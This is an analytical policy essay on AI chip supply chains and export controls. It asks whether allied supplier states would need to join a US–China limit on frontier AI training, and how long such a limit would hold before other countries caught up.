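| Step | Leading supplier | Country | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | United States | More than half of AI computing power sold |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Coating and developing machines | Tokyo Electron | Japan | 90% |
| Insulating film | Ajinomoto | Japan | Over 95% |
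| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 70% of contract chipmaking, and nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | South Korea | 80% together |

Some of these suppliers depend on other monopolies. ASML's EUV machines need mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources that an ASML subsidiary builds in San Diego, so Germany and the United States could each stop production of the machines. CSIS counts Germany among the states that hold chokepoints, while Belfield leaves it off his list of five states. CSIS also cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more. If every state that could interrupt production had to join an AI agreement, it would be hard to say where the list should end.

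### The case for making suppliers members

The Dutch government can refuse ASML a licence to export its more advanced machines. Dutch customs holds the export records, and Dutch prosecutors can charge a trader who lies about the buyer. The Netherlands introduced licence requirements for previously uncontrolled machines in June 2023, using an article of EU law that lets member states restrict unlisted goods for public security. Japan announced similar requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year.

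CSIS concludes that export controls depend on a government's willingness to act and its capacity to enforce them, as well as on its legal powers. This is a good argument for including allied states as members, because a government that helped write the agreement has a reason to look for people evading it, while a company that fears American penalties may do only what an American rule requires.

A supplier state that rejected the agreement could seriously weaken it. South Korea is the clearest case, because Samsung makes both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Samsung could use the Dutch, Japanese and American machines it already owns to make AI chips for any buyer that the United States and China wanted to block.

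Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on how few companies there are. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three, he points out, while each of the goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers. He would build the agreement out of today's export controls, in four phases:

1. Members give every top-end AI chip a unique identity and log its sales in a shared registry.
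2. They keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, so that the last known holder has to answer for a missing one. Auditors make random checks.
3. They require security features in new chips, which might include a way to confirm a chip's location or disable it remotely.
4. Only then do they start withholding chips from states that have not met the safety rules.

The agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, so ordinary trade in electronics could continue. Belfield expects the supplier states to take part because they would not want a "compute haven" to undercut their own safety rules. A compute haven is a country that attracts careless developers as a tax haven attracts money.

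His plan needs less from allied governments than the list of five states suggests. He thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies. Five of them (Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) are American, and Congress could order them to report without asking any ally. The sixth is TSMC, whose figures China would particularly want to see.

### How American law applies to a foreign machine

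The argument against membership is that Washington can already decide what most of these suppliers sell, partly without any special rule. If it barred American companies from ordering AI chips, TSMC would lose the customers for most of the leading AI chips it makes, and no Taiwanese official would have to agree.

Washington can use the foreign direct product rule to control chips and machines that no American company has designed or ordered. An ordinary export control covers goods leaving the country. This rule also covers some goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology or software, or with equipment that is itself a product of American technology. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended it to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip. The department counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it, so CSIS concludes that practically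 every chip in the world qualifies.

Suppose a South Korean company designs and builds a $10 million machine for depositing thin films on silicon, and a factory in Shanghai wants to buy it. The machine's only link to American technology is a $5 chip on the control board, which a Taiwanese factory made using American etching equipment.

1. The machine is of a type that Washington restricts, and it is going to China, so the rule may apply.
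2. The control board contains a chip made with American equipment, so the rule does apply. The chip's price is irrelevant.
3. South Korea has no exemption, so the company must ask the US Commerce Department for a licence.
4. Washington will probably refuse. If the company ships the machine anyway, it risks fines and could lose access to American parts and software.

Under the older test for foreign goods, which is based on the value of their controlled American content, the machine would not have needed an American license. The threshold for most goods bound for China is 25%, or $2.5 million in this example.

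The December 2024 extension would not have covered the same machine if a Dutch or Japanese company had built it. Washington exempted both countries because they had their own controls, and CSIS notes that South Korea might earn an exemption the same way. The rule therefore works partly as a threat that persuades governments to pass their own laws.

The rule is better at blocking sales than at making foreign companies cooperate. Washington can use it to stop a South Korean company from selling a machine to Shanghai, but not to send foreign inspectors into the company's factory. Washington can still attach conditions to the sales it permits. Its Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 presumes that advanced chips from foreign factories are restricted unless the factory or its partners can show otherwise, which gives factories a strong reason to document what they make.

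Allied governments have sometimes fought such rules and won. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. But when the European Union forbade its companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, Total, Maersk and many others left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States.

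ASML's position is closer to Total's, because it needs the American light sources and has large American customers. If the Dutch government ordered it to keep supplying China, ASML would face conflicting demands, but it would probably still comply with Washington. The 1982 case suggests that the outcome also depends on how much a quarrel with allies would harm the United States at the time.

### What the Dutch and Japanese did in 2023

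When the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, it spent months negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead of forcing their toolmakers to follow. An American official admitted at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023. Japan began enforcing its controls in July and the Netherlands in September. Chinese factories used the delay to stock up. According to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data cited by CSIS, China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

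The allies complied without belonging to any formal agreement, but they took nearly a year. A limit on AI chips would have the same problem if the United States and China announced it months before suppliers began to enforce it, because developers would buy as many chips as they could in the meantime and use them for years.

The allied controls also had gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal did not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping China make advanced chips, although American citizens could no longer do so. It also did not single out particular Chinese buyers or cover equipment for making chipmaking tools in China. Japan did not presume that licence applications would be refused, whereas the United States generally does for controlled chips.

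Some of these gaps reflect weaker laws. CSIS found that no American ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU has no list of restricted buyers outside its sanctions laws, and the allies mostly restrict goods by final use only when that use involves weapons or the military. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for coordinating controls on goods with military uses, is little help because it needs unanimous consent from members that include Russia and can take up to three years to add an item.

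Companies can easily avoid an export control that covers only goods leaving the country, as Japan has found. In 2019 it began requiring individual licences for exports of several chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, and the policy lost much of its effect.

Allied export controls usually apply to a type of product rather than to one country, which makes them a clumsy way to restrict China but might make them useful in an AI agreement. Officials could use the same licences for every destination and decide case by case, withholding chips from any state that rejected a training limit.

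### The MATCH Act dispute

Washington still thinks the allies do too little. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, would set them a deadline to do more. Its main targets are ASML and the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that without foreign tools "China can't make their own chips".

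Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that federal agencies would have 60 days to list the machines and factories covered, and the Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with the supplier states. If an ally had not agreed by then, the department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment.

Much of the argument is about maintenance, because chipmaking machines need constant attention and spare parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service machines in the Chinese factories concerned, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even when the machines are ones they could no longer sell to China today. Withholding service would also be a useful way to enforce an AI agreement. A factory whose machines go without parts gradually produces less,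 whereas chips already sold keep working for years. The supplier can also resume service if the dispute ends.

The Dutch accept some limits on sales to China but object to Washington setting them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but it sells older deep ultraviolet machines there, and the MATCH Act, a US bill, would restrict more of them. China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. The company has told investors to expect about 20% in 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

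The bill has moved forward despite these objections. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported a plan to add it and two other chip bills to the Senate's annual defence bill. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By early December, the Dutch parliament had written to Congress asking it to reconsider, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten was looking for support in Europe (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

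Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on 3 December. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. By then, negotiators had softened the section on maintenance so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so.

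Congress has not yet passed the defence package, so nobody knows whether the Dutch would give in. The dispute shows that a close ally can hold out for years over business worth a fifth of one company's revenue. It is also evidence against relying on American pressure alone, because Congress would have little reason to set a deadline if the existing rules and ordinary diplomacy had produced full compliance.

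### Pax Silica and the two suppliers that held back

The United States has a group for supplier states called Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to build AI supply chains among trusted partners, from minerals to data centres. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described the group's founding declaration as non-binding. Japan and South Korea signed at the start, but the Netherlands and Taiwan did not.

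Accounts of when the Netherlands joined differ. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* lists the Netherlands among the countries that announced the declaration in December 2025. The country attended the summit that month, but Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance* describes it as a "non-signing partner" at the time, and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* still counted it among the countries that had not signed in spring 2026.

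*The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) confirms that the country joined when its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on 24 June 2026. It gives 23 July as the day he made the decision public, which must be a slip for 23 June. The EU signed that same week, according to *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026).

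Taiwan has taken part in Pax Silica from the beginning but has never signed its declaration. In December 2025 American officials called Taiwan a "guest contributor", a label it shared with the EU, Canada and the OECD (Chen, Wu and Gorin, *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*). Taiwan and the United States agreed to "endorse the principles" of the declaration in a joint statement on 27 January 2026, but Focus Taiwan noted that the statement did not say whether Taiwan would sign.

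A Taiwanese deputy minister attended the second summit on 25 June, and Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reported Taiwan's status as "non-signatory participant". Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* listed 24 signatories after the summit, not including Taiwan. American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign later, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

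Whether a country has signed has had little to do with how well it cooperates on chips. The Netherlands joined in June and was still calling the American bill unacceptable in November. Taiwan has not signed, yet CSIS calls it the partial exception to allies' lack of China-wide controls on advanced chips. It also stops its citizens and companies from helping the Chinese chip industry. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and hopes for its protection, so it has strong reasons to cooperate whether or not it signs.

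Pax Silica also does not limit what anyone may do with AI, and its members want to sell more of it. The part most relevant to an AI agreement is PaxPass, a planned system that would verify cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs. The United States has committed $50 million to it. If PaxPass worked, officials could use similar records to check whether chips had reached the declared buyer.

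### Would the leverage work in a deal with China?

The United States built all these arrangements to restrict China, so a deal with China would change the allies' reasons for going along with them. Belfield attributes their present cooperation to worry about Chinese capabilities and the wish to stay on good terms with Washington. That worry would give Taiwan little reason to cooperate if Washington and Beijing were jointly asking it to sell fewer chips to everyone.

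The allies' financial interests could lead them to support or oppose a deal between the United States and China. China would probably ask for looser export controls in return, which would let ASML regain some of its lost sales. But a cap on global AI compute would reduce orders from chip factories everywhere. If China supplies 20% of ASML's revenue, the other 80% comes from places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A Dutch government willing to argue with Washington over the 20% would fight much harder to protect the rest. TSMC and SK Hynix could lose a larger share of their business because they depend more directly on demand for AI chips.

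On the other hand, few supplier states could hold out for long against both the United States and China. When the Netherlands moved towards the American controls, China's ambassador, Tan Jian, warned that the move "will not be without consequences". An ally that pleased one power risked punishment by the other. Under a joint deal, both powers would press an ally that refused, and it could avoid that pressure by complying. China has also given itself export control powers much like the American ones, including the power to restrict goods outside its own territory.

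China would still have reason to want more from the allies than obedience to the United States. The foreign direct product rule restricts sales to China and other foreign buyers, but it does not stop TSMC from sending extra chips to an American data centre. Suppose the deal allowed each country 500,000 new chips a year, and TSMC shipped 700,000 to the United States. American officials could grant any permission needed without disclosing it. China would therefore want a promise from the government hosting the factory, and a chip count from a source other than the US government.

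Chinese inspectors in a TSMC factory would alarm Taiwan, because China's government claims the island and Chinese chipmakers would want to learn how TSMC achieves such fine patterns. South Korea and the Netherlands would also worry about Chinese companies learning their technology.

Inspectors could, however, count TSMC's chips without learning how it makes them, by counting sealed packages as they left the building and checking serial numbers. Taiwan might accept this from a neutral body, much as it accepts international nuclear inspectors. The count would miss chips that left by another exit, so inspectors would have to compare it with deliveries of memory from South Korea. If South Korea had shipped memory for 700,000 processors and Taiwan had reported 500,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the difference.

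American law could be an obstacle too. Faisal reports that one of the other bills in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If it passed, a president could not offer Beijing those chips in return for a limit on training without going back to Congress.

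### A suppliers' club without China

Belfield's preferred members have the opposite problem. They control nearly all the best chips, but China also makes chips, and export controls on chips do not restrict those made and used there.

Chinese chip production is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, which makes it hard to compete with American companies, but it could be enough to break a fixed limit. If Chinese factories made the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s in a year, a cluster of that size could within hours break the ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

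The club could slow China down by refusing to sell new Dutch and Japanese machines or repair the ones Chinese factories still use. Mast thinks China will be unable to replace them for years. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warns that restrictions will only make Chinese rivals develop their own machines faster. Both could be right, because Chinese output might fall for several years and then recover with equipment that no outsider could shut off. Belfield concedes that his agreement would encourage China to build its own supply chain, but points out that today's controls already do. He judged in 2024 that full self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away.

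Even with a successful embargo, the club's members would need Chinese declarations and access to Chinese factories to know how many chips China was making and what it was doing with them. Under Belfield's agreement, any country that met the safety rules, including China, could buy the best chips, while current policy denies them to China however it behaves. If Beijing accepted that offer, the agreement would look less like a suppliers' club and more like a bargain between China and the United States that the suppliers helped to carry out.

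### Consent without membership

Whether allied states must be members depends on what the two powers want to do with the chip supply. If they only want to keep new chips from a third country, American law is probably enough for a few years. The United States controls most of the designs, the foreign direct product rule covers most of the rest, and China can restrict its own exports. Allied customs officers would catch more smugglers, but the policy wouldn't fail without them.

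A limit on the two powers' own chip supplies is different, because each would need proof of how many chips the other received. Taiwan and South Korea would have to consent to counts at their factories and share the results directly with Beijing as well as Washington. Separate agreements would be enough for this, as they would for inspections of data centres in third countries. The Netherlands could report where ASML's EUV machines go. ASML sells only a few dozen a year, so a secret factory would be much easier to spot from its machines than from its chips. Japan could add records of the coating equipment that such a factory would also need.

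To control the chip supply, the United States and China therefore need the allies' consent as suppliers but do not need them as members of the core. If the agreement also limited training within the allies' borders, they would be parties for that reason and not because they make chips.

A government that knows it can refuse may ask for a vote in return for its consent. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could join without much diplomatic trouble. Taiwan's cooperation matters most, but its membership would be harder to arrange because Beijing would reject any treaty that treated the island as a state. Both sides can find a way around this when they want to. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in January 2002, a few weeks after China did, as a "separate customs territory".

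## How long a two-country limit would last before others caught up

If only the United States and China stopped at today's frontier, their limit would last until the nearest developer outside it caught up. After that, the most capable AI system in the world would belong to a developer that had not agreed to any limit.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American halt alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a US–China halt that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before others did. They cite Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, for a comparison of countries' best models.

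### China's six months

Newer measurements broadly support the first estimate. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December. Its cyber skills matched those of an American model released in February, four months earlier.

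How far behind a model appears to be depends heavily on the test. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a software test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found, across 17 benchmarks, that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

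In July 2026, the gap between American and Chinese models briefly seemed to close. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had beaten the best public American models at front-end coding. But a joint evaluation by the British and American testing institutes found its cyber skills significantly below those of the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months.

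Six months is still a fair estimate for China, and four to ten months is plausible. Most of these comparisons cover only released models, so the true gap also depends on what companies in both countries have not released.

### The third developer

There is less evidence for the "couple of years". The obvious candidate for third place is the French company Mistral, which released a trillion-parameter model called Large 4 in October 2026. Saillofest ranks France third in the world because of this model (*Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, 2026). Downing agrees that it is the best model from outside the United States and China, but notes that it scored below open models from four Chinese companies (*Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, 2026).

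Neither ranking measures the lag in months, but Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, allows a rough calculation for an earlier model. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on the index, while OpenAI's o1-mini, released eight months earlier, scored 136.6. Mistral's score is uncertain, though, and the bottom of its range is slightly below the score of the original GPT-4, which was then 26 months old. Mistral's lag in mid-2025 could therefore have been anywhere from eight months to a little over two years, and the best single estimate is near eight months. Scher and colleagues may have overestimated how long a two-country halt would last.

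However, a lag measures only how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. It predicts when the follower will catch up only if the follower can match the leaders' past pace. Copying makes this easier at first, but a follower that has caught up with leaders who have stopped has nobody left to copy. Brundage and Werner point out that as the two superpowers advance, it becomes easier for others to replicate their systems. One method is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Decoder reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models.

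The outsider's speed could easily matter more than the leaders' head start, because today's frontier may not be the dangerous level. Scher and colleagues say they don't know how long it would take to get from the frontier to superintelligence. If the leaders would have needed three more years, and the nearest outsider is two years behind them, the outsider would need five years at the leaders' old pace. The halt would then have delayed superintelligence by two years. At half that pace, the outsider would need ten years, and the delay would be seven.

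### One year or ten

A simple way to test whether two countries are enough is to treat the limit as ending when an outsider catches up. A coalition is then enough for a pause of a given length if the nearest outsider is at least that far behind. The last column below uses the shorter lag suggested by the Mistral calculation.

| Length of pause | United States alone, China 6 months behind | United States and China, next developer 2 years behind | United States and China, next developer 8 months behind |
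|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| 1 year | Not enough | Enough | Not enough |
| 10 years | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |

The United States could maintain a three-month limit without China. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, a one-year limit would require both countries but no others. By any of these figures, the two countries alone could not maintain a ten-year limit.

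So the number of countries needed depends on what the pause is for. Plan A's opening halt of about six months is short enough for two countries to maintain alone. Scher and colleagues want a far longer pause. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Before lifting the restrictions, they would want to see researchers solve safety problems reliably for years, and that alone could take longer than a two-country limit would last.

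### Making up a fifteen-fold disadvantage

Computing power gives another way to estimate the lag. In the 2025 figures that Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had 15 times as much compute as the European Union. If the leaders stopped and the operations needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, Europe's 2025 stock would be enough to catch up in about two and a half years.

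Suppose the leaders' best model needs 75 units of compute, Europe has 5, and the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of three each year. The requirement drops to 25 units after one year and 8.3 after two. It reaches 5 units, a fifteenfold reduction, after log 15 / log 3 years, or about 2.5.

That is close to the "couple of years", but the agreement is partly luck, because the result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

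| Assumption | Calculation | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Europe pools its chips, and needs fall threefold a year | log 15 / log 3 | 2.5 |
| Europe splits its chips into five equal national projects | log 75 / log 3 | 3.9 |
| Needs fall only 1.5-fold a year | log 15 / log 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Needs fall threefold and Europe's chips also double each year | log 15 / log 6 | 1.5 |
| Europe starts with one discovery as big as the transformer | log (15 / 7.2) / log 3 | 0.7 |
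| All countries outside the pair pool their chips (18% against America's 72%) | log 4 / log 3 | 1.3 |

The weakest assumption is that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year and that the improvements would reach Europe. American and Chinese companies now do much of the research behind this trend. If a halt covered research as well as training, outsiders would have to make most of the discoveries themselves, and the rate might be closer to 1.5-fold a year. If algorithms stopped improving altogether, Europe could catch up only by getting more chips, which the two powers could try to deny it. Plan A's open research would instead speed up outsiders' progress.

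Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would leave Europe only about eight months behind, and it might come with little warning. An approach other than deep learning could need so little compute that the calculation would no longer apply.

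The fifteen-fold figure is probably too high, because no company uses a whole country's chips for one training run. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 AI chips. If each were as fast as an H100 and ran at the efficiency assumed earlier, Jupiter would do about 2.4 × 10^19 operations a second. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Jupiter could do that much arithmetic in 32 days. It could pass 10^24 FLOP, the threshold above which Scher and colleagues propose to ban training, in 12 hours. Jupiter therefore already has enough raw computing power to repeat a recent frontier training run, though not the many experiments that come before one.

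A ten-year pause that left research alone would fail even if every country signed it, because the number of chips needed for a run falls by a factor of three each year. Ten years of that trend would cut the requirement by a factor of 59,049, so a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need two. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt whether anyone could monitor them, so they would restrict research as well as chips.

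### A frontier project for the middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose that countries outside the two superpowers, which they call "bridge powers", build frontier models together. Each has some talent, data and computing power, but none can afford to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would have a few central laboratories, as CERN does in particle physics, and members would share the costs and the right to use the models.

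Their case for pooling is that countries can train one model together, and then each run it at home as much as they like. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, which summarises the plan, compares training a model to writing a book and using it to printing copies. Some of the computing power already exists or is on the way. Besides Jupiter, the EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

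The plan's main difficulty is that keeping up with the frontier gets more expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion. They expect members to need significantly more investment to keep up. They also warn that these projections are unreliable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, compared with their $1.1 billion.

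A halt by the United States and China would remove much of this difficulty. If the leaders stopped at the end of 2026, the middle powers' partnership could aim at the 2026 figures for as long as it needed to, and anyone who passed them would lead the world. A cluster and a training run at that level are projected to cost less than $7 billion together, and the EU alone has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing.

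There are good reasons to doubt the project would get that far. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, points out that no European model is near the top of the leaderboards and that European computing still depends on American cloud companies. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that "sufficient computing power" means American chips in practice. They also argue that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left for California decades ago and may not want to return.

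South Korea, like Europe, is a candidate to catch up. It wants to be among the top three AI countries and has the advantage of making its own memory chips. But it released only five notable models in 2025, according to a Stanford count cited in EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026).

If the United States and China stopped, the middle powers could probably match today's frontier within a few years, provided they had a strong reason to try. It is much less clear whether they could go far beyond it, because that would require research nobody has done.

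### Downloaded models and researchers who move

An outsider could start from an open model instead of its own. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. Many of these open models are Chinese, and anyone can copy them. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers. A company in India or Brazil could do the same and then train the model further.

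The gap in that period averaged eight points on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so an outsider who started from the best open model and improved it at that pace would close the gap in roughly seven months. Few outsiders could work that fast. Still, the estimate of a couple of years is based on how far behind other countries' own models are, and the head start could be much shorter if those countries started from downloaded models.

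Governments also cannot recall copies of open models that have already been released. An open model normally becomes outdated within months as the frontier advances, but a halt would keep it close to the frontier indefinitely. The United States and China could lengthen their head start by stopping new open releases well before they stopped training. If they stopped releases two years earlier, outsiders would have to start from a model that was already two years old when training stopped. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for such restrictions anyway as open models approach dangerous levels of capability.

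Researchers could move too. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. If the two countries banned their work, a well-funded laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi would look more attractive, and whoever moved there would bring knowledge of unpublished methods. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though the country still has more of them than any other.

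The US government could forbid its citizens to help foreign developers, as it already does with advanced Chinese chipmaking. But it would have little power over a French citizen who left a job in San Francisco and went home.

A large company would find it harder to move than its staff would, because most of its chips are in American data centres, where American law would still apply. A small company with good ideas and rented computing power could leave much more easily. Even a few such moves would undermine the assumption that outsiders must make their own discoveries.

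### The missile treaty that left China out

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having any ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but left almost every other country free to build them. By the middle of 1991, the two parties had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles.

China had not signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and kept building missiles. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95% of which would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

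The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew, formally because Russia had broken it. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia later deployed, and NATO endorsed the accusation in December 2018. But when Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he complained about China as well as Russia.

Russia's violation explains the American withdrawal better than China's missiles do. China had been building these missiles for decades while the treaty held, and America's European allies supported the withdrawal because of Russia. China's missiles probably made Washington less interested in saving the treaty, since some American officials wanted similar weapons in Asia. Countries outside the treaty may also have contributed to Russia's violation. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that countries near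 Russia were acquiring the missiles it had given up. Later that year Moscow and Washington invited all other countries to join the ban, but China did not join.

The pact lasted 31 years despite this gap. One reason is that its main purpose was to remove missiles from Europe, and Chinese missiles aimed at Taiwan or Japan did not undo that. An AI pact would have less of this protection, because a superintelligence that escaped human control in France or South Korea would threaten the United States and China as much as one that escaped at home.

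Russia's violation of the INF Treaty shows that a limit can also fail because a member cheats. A member is already at the frontier, so its cheating could end a two-country limit long before any third country caught up. Adding members would not necessarily help, since China's signature on the treaty would not have stopped Russia from building its missile.

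## How other states would be brought in, and how they might respond

If only the United States and China kept to a limit on AI, developers elsewhere could exceed it within a couple of years, so the two governments would have to bring in other states before then. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the dangers of AI. For the rest, they propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure, then imposing sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips, and, as a last resort, disrupting their AI projects.

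The United States and China already use several of these tools, but mostly to win countries away from each other. Some of them would be hard to use jointly.

### What the two could offer or threaten together

Computing power would be the easiest thing to offer. Scher and colleagues give a price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, so 1,000 chips for each of 100 countries would cost about $3.1 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. By comparison, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that five American companies will make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026. There is demand for such an offer. Participants at a November summit on AI safety in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Clusters of 1,000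 chips are large enough for a banned run, so the donors would have to put them in monitored data centres.

Rich countries can buy their own chips, so they would want something else. They would also ask how reliable the offer was. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the order. A government that remembered this would want a promise that nobody could cut it off again. The United States and China could hardly give one, because they would enforce the limit partly by threatening to cut countries off.

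Security is harder to offer jointly. Japan relies on the United States for protection largely because of China, so a joint guarantee would not reassure it much. More plausibly, Washington would work on its allies and Beijing on its partners. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs because the United States had put the alliance and American nuclear finance at risk. That kind of pressure works on countries that need a protector, and India and France need one less.

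The United States and China have more practice with joint sanctions. Both voted for UN sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, and they supported harsher ones over the next eleven years. North Korea tested five more bombs in that time. It was poor, isolated and heavily dependent on Chinese trade, so it should have been an easy target. The countries most able to build frontier AI would be much harder to pressure. France, for example, could veto any UN Security Council sanctions against it, so the United States and China would have to act outside the UN against a large trading partner of both.

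Either the United States or China would probably carry out any sabotage alone while the other ignored it, because a joint operation would require sharing methods that each might want to use against the other. Sabotage also tends to cause only a short delay. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months.

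These tools look strong against small or poor countries but weak against rich, well-armed ones, which are also the most likely to reach the frontier. The exception is control over the supply of new chips, which even France and Japan need to import.

### The treaty that two rivals drafted

The best precedent for two rivals writing rules for everyone is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington and Moscow put forward competing drafts in 1965 and spent two years reconciling them. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical texts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other governments then won substantial changes:

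| Subject | Identical drafts, August 1967 | Treaty, July 1968 |
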